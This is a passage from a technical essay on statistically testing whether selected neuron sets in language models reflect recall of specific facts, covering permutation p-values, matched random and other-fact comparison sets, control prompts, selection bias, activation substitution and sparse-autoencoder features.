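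The researcher must select all the sets with the same thresholds and at the same token position, because position can make a large difference. In a study of medical questions, *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) made separate lists of the 50 neurons that best predicted wrong answers at different token positions. In each of four models, the lists shared at most 3.2 percent of their combined neurons.

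Overlap also matters, because sets for the same relation often share neurons. If two sets of four neurons share one with an activation of 6, and the other neurons in both have activations of 1, both sets have a mean of 2.25, mostly because of the shared neuron. Leaving out shared neurons makes the comparison more sensitive to what is distinctive about each fact, but, like the discount for recurring neurons, it may also discard part of the mechanism of recall. It seems best to report the result both with and without the shared neurons.

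Other-fact sets can also be too strict a comparison. Enrichment may retrieve Ireland's currency as well as its capital. The currency set's activation would then rise because of genuine recall, and subtracting it would understate recall of the capital. Reading activations at the last token of the prompt should reduce this problem, since the model has to produce only the capital there.

### Turning many draws into a p-value

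One random set may happen to score unusually high or low, so the researcher draws many. If $b$ of $B$ random sets score at least as high as the selected set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why one has to add 1 to both $b$ and $B$. If the selected set were another random draw, its score would be equally likely to take any of the $B + 1$ places in the ranking, so the probability that it would come in place $b + 1$ or higher is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The simpler fraction $b/B$ estimates the share of all possible random sets that score at least as high, but using it as a p-value produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 5 percent, a result would count as significant when $b$ is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5 percent of the time.

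The simpler fraction can also be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws each. About 30 genes would have a p-value of zero by chance, and no correction for the number of tests could remove them. A study that tests a separate neuron set for each of thousands of facts would have the same problem.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that, under its assumptions, the formula is exact when all the draws are distinct and none repeats the original arrangement. Phipson and Smyth show that drawing with replacement makes it slightly conservative. The difference hardly matters for neuron sets drawn from a whole layer, but narrow matching can leave few distinct sets. If each of four neurons has only three acceptable matches, there are 81 possible control sets, and the p-value can't fall below 1/82, or about 0.012.

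The number of random draws also limits how low the p-value can be. Yavuz drew one random set per question, so the p-value for a single question could be no lower than 0.5. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, changed a model's hidden state along a direction tied to the country in a question and compared the effect with that of eight random changes of the same length. With eight draws, the lowest possible p-value is 0.11. Both studies can combine evidence across questions. If the selected set scores higher than its one random set on all of ten independent questions, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 1,024. But in a study of activations, scoring more random sets requires no further runs of the model, so there is little reason to stop at eight.

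To test an average over many facts, the researcher replaces every fact's set in each draw and recomputes the whole average. For other-fact sets, this means shuffling the sets among the facts. Suppose that chain of thought raises the average score by 0.40. These invented results show how the choice of comparison sets could change the conclusion:

| Comparison sets | Average rise | Draws with a rise of at least 0.40 | p-value |
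|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.02 | 0 of 999 | 0.001 |
| Matched | 0.28 | 24 of 999 | 0.025 |
| Other-fact | 0.39 | 379 of 999 | 0.38 |

The third row shows that neurons selected for other facts rose almost as much as those selected for the facts in the question. Without that row, the results would suggest that chain of thought strengthens recall of the facts in the question. Chain of thought may instead have made the model more active in answering questions generally, or added features to which all these neurons respond.

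### Correlated neurons

The proper unit of comparison is the average of a whole set. Computing a p-value from individual neurons, for example with a t-test on the 26 neurons for the French capital and 1,000 others, treats the 26 neurons as independent pieces of evidence. They aren't if one unrelated feature can raise several of them together.

Drawing whole sets at random doesn't fully solve the problem, because random neurons are generally less correlated than selected ones. Suppose that any two neurons in the selected set have a correlation of $\rho$ and that the neurons in a random set are uncorrelated. The average of $n$ selected neurons then varies more than the average of $n$ random neurons by a factor of

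$$\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho = 0.1$ and the averages are normally distributed, a selected set with no special connection to the prompt will exceed the top 5 percent of random sets more often than it should:

| Neurons in the set | Ratio of standard deviations | False positives at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.14 | 7% |
| 26 | 1.87 | 19% |
| 100 | 3.30 | 31% |

A larger set makes the error worse, because averaging removes most of the variation in the random sets but little of the variation that the selected neurons share. Matching each neuron's mean and variance doesn't help, because it doesn't match the correlations between neurons. Sets selected for other facts are better in this respect, because the same procedure chose them and their neurons therefore probably have similar correlations, as long as one keeps each set intact when shuffling.

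### Circular comparisons

The p-value also means little if the researcher computes it on the prompts used to select the neurons. Selection alone would make these neurons outscore most random sets on those prompts. Neuroscientists made similar errors when they chose parts of a brain scan and used the same data to measure how well those parts correlated with behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends running the entire interpretability method on a network with random weights, which can't have learned anything, and comparing the result with that for the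 trained network. For a neuron-set score, this would mean selecting a set for Dublin in the random network as well. If that set also scored higher than its own matched random sets, the selection procedure would be producing the advantage without any stored fact.

### Random neurons in the prediction of wrong answers

The most thorough comparisons with random neurons come from research on hallucinations, the false answers that models give with apparent confidence. Like Vaddi and Vaddi, the researchers trained classifiers to predict wrong answers, so their studies don't measure recall of a named fact.

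Derogar Odolou and colleagues read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, to choose neurons whose readings differed most between prompts that led to true answers and prompts that led to false ones. They then trained classifiers on these neurons and on several controls, using as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. These are the probabilities that the classifier ranks a false answer above a true one, with 0.5 as chance:

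| Neurons | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Uniform random, mean of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| High variance but low rank | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest rank | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The uniform draws did slightly better than the selected neurons in all three models, although such draws are usually easy to beat. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many highly ranked neurons in the later layers carry overlapping information. A random draw covers more layers, and with thousands of neurons the classifier can find enough useful ones. The neurons with high variance but low rank show that variance alone doesn't make a set informative.

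The order changes when the sets are small. For sizes from 4 to 256 neurons, Derogar Odolou and colleagues drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every size, with the largest margin for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, they beat it at sizes up to 64 neurons in Mistral, slightly at sizes up to 128 in Llama, and at no size in Qwen.

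Beating the average of the random sets shows little, since roughly half of the random sets also beat it. With 250 draws, the study could have reported p-values as low as 0.004, but it reports means and standard deviations instead. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the selected sets mostly stayed within one standard deviation of the random mean.

Vankadaru and colleagues found much the same in three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They worked within the single layer that best predicted wrong answers, so their random neurons also came from that layer. The selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the advantage had disappeared by about 300 neurons. Classifiers using 500 random neurons scored between 0.763 and 0.859, within 0.01 of the best result for each model. Classifiers using the whole layer scored lower, between 0.739 and 0.815.

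Sets of 4 or 26 neurons are within the range of sizes where selection helped in both studies. This is mildly encouraging for neuron-set scores, but the results for larger sets suggest that information about whether an answer will be right is spread over much of the model. A high reading in a few selected neurons may then be one of many signs of a general condition, such as familiarity with the topic.

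Vankadaru and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations to see whether the selected neurons influenced the answers. Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on their measure, and changing random neurons shifted it by 0.008. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which just includes zero. The selected neurons predicted wrong answers well, but they had little or no more influence on those answers than random neurons did.

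### Patterns in the texts that activate a neuron

Researchers often support a selected set by finding a common theme in the texts on which its neurons are most active. This evidence also needs a random comparison. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took the ten sentences with the highest values on each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and each of 33 random directions, along with 29 groups of random sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in each group without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the groups from neurons and 82 percent of those from random directions, but in only 14 percent of the random groups.

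The patterns also depended on where the sentences came from. Among questions from Quora, one neuron was most active on those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia text, the sentences that activated it most described events on particular dates, and in novels they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

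The neurons in that study are coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not MLP neurons. MLP neurons have their own nonlinearity, so they may differ more from random directions than these coordinates do. The comparison with random directions is easy to repeat, however, and without it a coherent list of sentences about Ireland is weak evidence that a neuron is specific to Ireland.

### What a random set cannot show

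A selected set can score higher than every matched random set and still contain no information about the particular fact. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that affected its answers about capitals far more than random neurons did, but found no sign that they contained information about the specific capital. A small p-value shows only that the selected neurons differ from the matched ones on these prompts. They may differ because they respond to the word "capital", to the format of the question or to the position where an answer is expected.

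Other-fact sets can exclude many of these explanations, but they can't separate recall from other responses to the same content. Suppose the set for Ireland's capital scores higher than the sets for Paris and the Irish currency on the prompt "The capital of Ireland is". Its neurons may be active because the model is retrieving "Dublin", or because "capital" and "Ireland" occur together in the prompt. Every set is scored on the same prompt, so to distinguish these explanations the researcher has to test the same neurons on different prompts.

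## Comparing prompts that do and do not call for the fact

A control prompt resembles the test prompt but doesn't require recalling the fact. The researcher scores the same selected neurons on both prompts. If the control score is equally high, the high score on the test prompt is poor evidence of recall. Each control prompt can rule out only some of the other explanations for a high score, so a study needs several kinds of control prompt.

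### Control prompts for one fact

With "The capital of Ireland is" as the test prompt, a full set of controls for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) might look like this:

| Control | Example | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, another relation | "The currency of Ireland is" | The neurons respond to Ireland |
| Same relation, another subject | "The capital of France is" | The neurons respond to requests for a capital |
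| Another fact with the same answer | "Eavan Boland was born in" | The neurons make the word "Dublin" more likely |
| Invented subject | "The capital of Velmora is" | The neurons respond to the form of the question, or to guessing |
| Answer supplied in the context | "Dublin is the capital of Ireland. The capital of Ireland is" | The neurons are active even when the model copies the answer |
| Unrelated text of equal length | "She left the keys on" | The neurons are active on most text |

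The researcher should write several prompts of each kind, because every prompt adds features of its own. "The currency of Ireland is" removes the request for a capital but adds the topic of money. When matching the length of the unrelated text, the researcher should count tokens rather than words, because the two counts may differ.

Changing only the relation leaves Ireland in both prompts, so neurons for capitals can still produce a difference in the score. Changing only the subject has the opposite weakness, because neurons for Ireland can produce the difference. Adding the prompt "The currency of France is" makes it possible to remove both contributions:

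$$I = S_{\text{Ireland, capital}} - S_{\text{Ireland, currency}} - S_{\text{France, capital}} + S_{\text{France, currency}}$$

If the score is a contribution from the country plus a contribution from the relation, $I$ is zero. Suppose the four scores, in the order of the formula, are 2.3, 1.6, 1.9 and 1.3. The test prompt scores 0.7 higher than the question about Ireland's currency and 0.4 higher than the question about the French capital, but $I$ is only 0.1. Most of each difference therefore comes from neurons that respond to the country or the relation separately, which isn't evidence of recall. A positive $I$ doesn't prove recall, since a neuron may respond to "Ireland" and "capital" together without helping to produce "Dublin".

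The prompt about Eavan Boland, a poet born in Dublin, changes everything except the answer. A high score on it suggests that the neurons promote "Dublin" regardless of the question. Such neurons may still help the model answer the question about the capital, but their activation doesn't show which fact the model is recalling. The KN Scores study used the sentences ending in "Paris" as this kind of control.

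Dublin is both Ireland's capital and its largest city, so a model could answer correctly by naming the best-known Irish city, without recalling which city is the capital. Australia is a better test case because that shortcut would lead to Sydney, and the capital is Canberra.

### Invented subjects and correct guesses

A model can't recall a fact about a subject that doesn't exist, but it may still answer confidently. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may be recalling where Lindgren was born, or it may be guessing from her Swedish-sounding name.

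To separate these cases, they used a name generator to create subjects and put them into standard question templates. They counted an answer as confident if the model ranked it in its top three predictions for at least five wordings. From the confident answers, they kept those with one identifiable shortcut, such as a clue in the person's name or a word that the template makes likely. This produced 8,414 prompt-answer pairs for Llama 2 7B, so consistent answers across wordings are not enough to establish recall.

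Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that researchers often use to study recall, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorised the fact. These counts are estimates, because the researchers used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in the training data. But even if the counts are only roughly right, a researcher who treats every correct answer as recall will include many that are not.

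They found that MLP blocks in the middle layers were important when the model had probably memorised the fact, while late MLP blocks at the last token of the prompt were critical for guesses and shortcuts. A score that averages neurons in the upper layers at the last token may therefore depend heavily on the part of the model that produces guesses. This inference is based on the influence of whole blocks, so a particular neuron set could behave differently.

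The invented name determines what the control tests. "Velmora" gives little hint of a city, so it mainly tests whether the neurons respond to the form of the question. To test for shortcuts, one could select neurons for (Eavan Boland, place of birth, Dublin) and score them on a prompt about an invented person with an Irish-sounding name. If the scores are equal, the measure can't distinguish recalling the poet's birthplace from guessing it from her name.

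### Supplying the answer in the context

When a passage before the question contains the answer, a model can rely less on recall. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) studied this with the same 1,209 facts in *From RAGs to rich parameters*. For each question, they had GPT-4 write a passage that contained the answer once, then compared how Llama-2 7B and Phi-2 answered with and without the passage.

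One of their methods was causal tracing, which corrupts part of the prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores one internal activation to its original value and measures how much the right answer's probability recovers. On 50 questions in Llama-2 7B, restoring MLP activations at the last token of the subject raised that probability by 0.2 without the passage and by 0.0375 with it. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) extended the comparison to more than 1,200 facts and again found a reduced effect.

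The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject in prompts without a passage, but both the subject and the passage in prompts with one. With more of the prompt corrupted, restoring any one activation should help less. Their other experiment is more convincing. With the passage present, blocking attention from the last token to the subject lowered the answer's probability by less than 5 percent, while blocking attention to the answer in the passage lowered it by about 20 percent in Llama-2 and 25 percent in Phi-2. The models seem to have relied mainly on copying from the passage, though they may also have recalled the fact.

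A researcher who adds "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" before the question can't tell whether the model recalled the answer or copied it. Adding "Cork is the capital of Ireland" instead resolves this, because a model that answers "Cork" has followed the context. If the neurons for Dublin are just as active in that case, their average activation doesn't measure what determines the answer. The added sentence also repeats "capital" and "Ireland", so the comparison should include a prompt that repeats these words without naming a city, such as "Ireland has a capital. The capital of Ireland is".

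### The original test on sentences from the web

Dai and colleagues recognised that it would be unfair to test their neurons on the templates used to select them, so they collected new sentences through the Bing search engine. For each fact, they took ten sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, and assumed that most of these express the fact. They hid the answer and read the neurons at the blank. They also took ten sentences that mention only the subject, and ten random sentences from the collection. In the sentences that mention only the subject, they hid a random word. The first version of the paper and the later one, which uses a stricter selection, give almost the same average activations:

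| Sentences | Selected neurons, first version | Selected neurons, later version | Neurons ranked by activation, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer | 0.451 | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Subject only | 0.020 | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons selected by attribution had activations close to zero unless the sentence contained both the subject and the answer. The neurons selected for high activation were active on all the sentences, and their average activation was only about 10 percent higher on sentences with the fact than on random ones. This is strong evidence against the idea that the attribution method picks only neurons that are active on most text. It also shows that the neurons picked by attribution do not respond to the subject alone.

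Sentences that express the fact can also differ from those that don't in the kind of word the blank hides. The blank hides a city name in a sentence about Ireland and Dublin, but it may hide "the" or "green" in a sentence that mentions only Ireland. A neuron that makes city names more likely would be active at the first blank and not at the second. A closer control would hide "Cork" in a sentence about Cork and Ireland, so that both blanks call for an Irish city.

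The paper's examples come closer to this, since the subject and the hidden answer stay the same and only the relation changes. Dai and colleagues ranked sentences containing both the subject and the answer by the neurons' average activation. For (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku), "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan" averaged 9.40, while "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan" averaged 0.54. For the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik, a sentence stating that he was born in Vienna averaged 5.33, and one stating that he studied there averaged −0.31. The lowest-ranked sentences for Ireland conveyed that Dublin is a city in Ireland but not that it is the capital.

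These examples are not typical, however. The four published values for Azerbaijan imply an average of at least 2.2 over its ten sentences, about five times the average for all facts. Many other sets must respond much more weakly to sentences that supposedly express their fact. Some of those sentences may not express it, since a sentence can mention Ireland and Dublin without saying that Dublin is the capital.

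In a forum discussion of Dai and colleagues' paper, a commenter identified as Paul objected to the conclusion drawn from the examples, arguing that neurons selected because they respond to various arrangements of "Azerbaijan", "Baku" and "capital" should activate less when one of these words is removed, whether or not they have anything to do with knowledge. The person who started the discussion had praised the paper highly but later called this sceptical view "quite reasonable".

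The objection seems right about the examples with capital cities, where the highest-ranked sentences all contain the word "capital" and the lowest-ranked ones don't. It is weaker against the averages, because the web sentences vary much more in wording than the templates. But the averages still don't show whether the neurons respond to the relation itself or to a few words that usually express it.

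The same commenter doubted that the neurons are specific to one fact. In the paper's first version, suppressing about six of BERT's 36,864 neurons lowered the probability of correct answers about unrelated facts by 0.39 percent on average. The drop is small, but the commenter thought it rather large for a model trained to work with a random tenth of its activations switched off. Some of the selected neurons may therefore contribute to other facts.

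### Separate prompts for selection and scoring

The selection effect that may explain part of the drop in KN Scores can produce a high score even when no neuron has any connection to the fact. Write the activation of neuron $i$ on prompt $x$ as

$$h_i(x) = r_i + e_i(x)$$

where $r_i$ is its average activation over all prompts that call for the fact, and $e_i(x)$ is the part that depends on the particular prompt. The average of $e_i$ over all such prompts is zero. But a procedure that favours active neurons tends to choose those for which $e_i$ happened to be large on the selection prompt. On average, the score is therefore higher on the selection prompt than on a new one by

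$$E\big[e_i(x_{\text{selection}}) \mid i \text{ selected}\big] > 0$$

The bias can be large. If a layer has 14,336 neurons, every $r_i$ is zero, and the $e_i$ are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, the four neurons most active on one prompt will have an average activation of about 3.7 on that prompt. Their expected average on any other prompt is zero, so comparing the selection prompt with a control prompt would show a difference of about 3.7 without any recall.

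Averaging the activations over nine wordings before choosing the neurons would reduce this to about 1.2, as long as the $e_i$ are independent between wordings. Selecting by attribution should also reduce it, since attribution considers the neuron's influence as well as its activation. Neither removes it completely, so the researcher should set some wordings aside before selecting neurons and compute the score only on those. The researcher should also fix the number of neurons, the thresholds and the token position without looking at the reserved prompts. If the procedure finds neurons by comparing test prompts with control prompts, both kinds must be separate from the ones used for scoring.

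When there are few wordings, each can be used once to select neurons and once to score them. With nine, a researcher could select neurons on five wordings and score them on the other four, then swap the groups and average the two scores. The two groups may produce quite different sets of neurons, as Chen, Cao and colleagues' findings on LLaMA3-8B suggest. In that case the researcher should report both scores, because a measure that depends heavily on which wordings were used for selection isn't a reliable measure of recall.

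New wordings remove only the part of the response that varies between wordings. If every prompt contains the word "capital", any response to that word remains, so the reserved prompts should include some without it, such as "Ireland's seat of government is the city of".

### Shared words and shared meanings

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* directly measures how much neurons respond to words themselves. Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 English nouns and verbs with several meanings and built four types of sentence pairs, based on whether the two target words were the same and whether their meanings were the same. For example, "bank" could mean a financial institution in both sentences, or a financial institution in one and a riverside in the other. They recorded MLP neuron activations at the target word in each sentence and measured how similar the two patterns were.

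The similarity was highest when both the word and the meaning were the same, and lowest when both were different. The same word with a different meaning produced more similarity than a different word with the same meaning, with averages of 0.117 and 0.076 in LLaMA-2-70B. The same order held for all nine models in the study, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

They expressed the advantage of word form over meaning as a share of the full range:

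$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{both same}} - M_{\text{both different}}}$$

where $M$ is the average similarity. A positive value means that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, the value fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Even in the upper layers, where many studies find their knowledge neurons, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning.

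Individual neurons showed the same tendency. Ait Hou and Hwa identified neurons in GPT-2 that were reliably active for a particular word and compared their activations for its two meanings. The difference was less than half a standard deviation for 67.3 percent of these neurons and more than two standard deviations for only 0.1 percent. A simple classifier using neurons that don't distinguish the meanings could identify the word about 85 percent of the time, but the correct meaning only 42 percent of the time. With neurons chosen because they distinguish the meanings, it identified the correct meaning 91 percent of the time.

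Activations at a word unsurprisingly depend on the word, because the model starts from a vector for it. In GPT-2, the input vectors had an $R_{\text{lex}}$ of 0.71 before any layer processed them. The decline in later layers suggests that the model gradually replaces information about form with information about meaning. A neuron-set score usually uses activations at the prompt's last token, such as "is" in "The capital of Ireland is". The word "capital" can affect neurons there only through attention, so its influence may be weaker than the study's numbers suggest.

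A researcher can measure that influence by applying the same design to whole prompts:

| | Contains "capital" | Doesn't contain "capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for Dublin | "The capital of Ireland is" | "Ireland's seat of government is the city of" |
| Doesn't call for Dublin | "The tax on capital gains in Ireland is" | "The currency of Ireland is" |

If the neurons are active because the model is recalling the capital, both prompts in the top row should have high scores. If the neurons are responding to the word, both prompts on the left should have high scores. This comparison is the most direct answer to the forum objection because it separates the words from the question they usually express.

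### Substituting activations from other prompts

A researcher can also intervene by giving the selected neurons the values they take on the control prompt, instead of setting them to zero. If the answer doesn't change, the values specific to the test prompt weren't important. Yavuz used this kind of resampling in two studies of small models.

Yavuz started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its researchers asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, the character who kills Simba's father. When they removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons left the probability at 0.91. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect.

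Both studies changed the activations of 12 selected neurons at the last token of the prompt and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for one alternative, before the model converts scores into probabilities. Twelve neurons have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

The first study used ten questions about capitals, each with two options labelled A and B, in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to the effect of the group. Zeroing the group also reduced the margin on reworded questions, and reduced it by 24 percent on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

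But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by no more than about 1 percent, whether or not the correct option had the same letter in both questions. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 from their average on the other questions.

These numbers explain why the two interventions gave such different results. If each neuron's effect on the margin is proportional to its activation, with a constant $g_i$, then

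$$\text{effect of zeroing} = \sum_i g_i h_i, \qquad \text{effect of substitution} = \sum_i g_i (h_i - h_i')$$

where $h_i'$ is the activation on the other question. The difference $h_i - h_i'$ is only about 5 percent of $h_i$, so substitution should change the margin by roughly 1.3 percent even if all the differences push it in the same direction. The model needs these neurons to be active at about their usual level, but they show no sign of containing information about Paris or any other particular capital.

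An average of these 12 activations would be a very poor measure of recall, because it would barely vary between capitals even though the neurons have a large effect on the answers. Qwen3-0.6B may still have neurons specific to individual capitals, since the selection covered only two layers and favoured neurons with a large effect when set to zero. The two-option format may also have favoured neurons that help to choose between letters.

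The second study used two-hop questions modelled on the riddle, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", in which France is the intermediate entity. Yavuz wrote 20 questions and kept those each model could answer reliably, which left 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. He took the neurons' activations on a question about the intermediate entity alone and copied them into the two-hop question. He selected 12 neurons for each question by how much this copying reduced the margin.

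| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model came to prefer the intermediate entity | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions on which its written answer began with that entity | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Same, with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Shifted questions where separate subsets each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

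The full group was rarely necessary. For the question about *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that shifted the preference had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. For some other questions, one neuron was enough. In many cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each produce the shift. This was more common when the model's original margin was small, but Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small margin after seeing some of the results.

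These neurons were much more specific than those in the first study. On their own questions, copying their activations typically reduced the margin by 152 to 189 percent. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the model prefers the intermediate entity. On other questions, copying the same neurons' activations reduced the margin by only 9 to 18 percent, even when the activations came from the appropriate question about the intermediate entity.

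Substituting activations from a different two-hop question reduced the margin by 85 to 92 percent, about half as much as copying from the matching question, even though those activations were unrelated to the intermediate entity. The neurons clearly matter for the particular question, but part of the shift towards "Simba" or "France" comes from disruption rather than from information about Simba or France.

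A further problem for a neuron-set score is that separate subsets of neurons can each be sufficient to change the answer. The model may rely on one subset for one prompt and another for the next. A score based on the first subset could then fall even though the model recalls the fact on both prompts. Yavuz showed only that separate subsets are sufficient under intervention, so whether models switch between them in ordinary use is an open question.

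Both studies are small. The first used ten questions for selection and ten for replication, and the second used at most 11 per model, in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. But the results of zeroing and substitution differ so much in the first study that the small number of questions matters little, at least for that model and format.

### One corrected score

A control prompt and a random set correct for different things, so a measurement should use both. To see why, divide the score of neuron set $K$ on prompt $x$ into three parts:

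$$S_K(x) = a_K + b(x) + c_K(x)$$

Here $a_K$ is the set's usual level of activation, $b(x)$ is the effect of the prompt on all comparable neurons, and $c_K(x)$ is the response of this particular set to this particular prompt. Subtracting the score on a control prompt removes $a_K$ but leaves the change in $b$. Subtracting the average change in matched random sets removes that as well. The corrected score is

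$$E = \big[S_K(x_{\text{test}}) - S_K(x_{\text{control}})\big] - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{r=1}^{B}\big[S_{R_r}(x_{\text{test}}) - S_{R_r}(x_{\text{control}})\big]$$

where $R_1, \dots, R_B$ are the random sets, matched in layer and activation level. In words, it is the rise in the selected set from the control prompt to the test prompt, minus the average rise in the random sets.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the selected set for Dublin scores 2.00 on "The currency of Ireland is" and 2.30 on a reserved wording of the question about the capital. The rise is 0.30, or 15 percent, which might look like clear evidence of recall. But 250 matched random sets rise by 0.22 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The corrected score is therefore

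$$E = 0.30 - 0.22 = 0.08$$

This is 1.6 standard deviations above the average for random sets. If 14 of the 250 sets rise by at least 0.30, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + 14}{1 + 250} \approx 0.06$$

so the result just misses the usual threshold of 5 percent. Suppose also that sets selected for other facts rise by 0.27 on average. Then the original rise consists of these parts:

| Part of the rise | Amount |
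|---|---|
| Shared with matched random neurons | 0.22 |
| Shared with neurons selected for other facts | 0.05 |
| Specific to the set for this fact | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.30 |

Only a tenth of the rise is specific to the fact, and even that may be due to chance. If the rises in the other-fact sets are normally distributed, also with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 27 percent of those sets would rise by 0.30 or more. This would suggest that the test prompt increased activity in neurons that help to answer questions, with little sign that the increase had to do with Dublin.

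The p-value is calculated for two fixed prompts and concerns only the choice of neurons. To show that the result holds more generally, the researcher has to repeat the comparison with other wordings and other facts. The researcher also has to compute $E$ for each kind of control prompt, because matched random sets don't remove responses that the selected neurons share.

Using six kinds of control prompt provides six opportunities to find a small p-value, so a researcher shouldn't choose the most favourable one. If the claim is that the set outperforms random neurons against every control, the largest of the six p-values is the right one to report, and it needs no further correction. The table sets out what different patterns of results allow one to conclude:

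| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The selected set rises no more than matched random sets | The score provides no evidence of recall |
| It rises more than random sets but no more than other-fact sets | Neurons that help to answer questions became more active |
| It rises more than other-fact sets, but only when the control changes the relation | The neurons probably respond to the relation or its wording |
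| It stays high when the model copies a false answer from the context | The score doesn't track the source of the answer |
| It rises more than other-fact sets against every control, on reserved prompts | The response is specific to this question, and recall is a plausible explanation |
| The same holds, and substituting activations from the control prompts makes the correct answer less likely | The neurons' specific activations also contribute to the answer |

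## Replacing neurons with sparse-autoencoder features

The corrected score removes interference after the researcher averages the neurons. The researcher could instead average units that pick up less interference. The usual candidates are the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). To score recall of (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the researcher would find features that contribute to "Dublin" and average their values on a new prompt.

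### How an SAE computes its features

Let $h$ be the vector of activations at one point in the model, such as the hidden layer of an MLP block. In the standard design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before comparing newer ones, the SAE computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each coordinate of $f$ is the value of one feature, and $f$ usually has many more coordinates than $h$. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a sum of the columns of $W_{dec}$, which are the features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Training minimises

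$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the sum of the feature values, which encourages the SAE to use few features. Training keeps the columns of $W_{dec}$ at a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the columns.

The penalty also lowers the feature values. If one feature is present with strength $a$ and the SAE has learned its direction exactly, the loss for a feature value $f$ is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$. This is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, a strength of 1 gives a value of 0.875, and a strength of 0.1 gives zero.

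A newer design, the JumpReLU SAE, leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their values. In the same example, using the feature adds 0.25 to the loss and leaving it out adds $a^2$. Using it therefore gives a lower loss only if its strength $a$ exceeds 0.5, so this design also removes weak features.

### A recall score over features

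If $F$ is the set of features selected for a fact, the recall score is

$$S_F(x,t) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{k \in F} f_k(x,t)$$

where $f_k(x,t)$ is the value of feature $k$ at token position $t$ of prompt $x$. The values can't be negative, so two strongly active features never cancel as gated neurons can.

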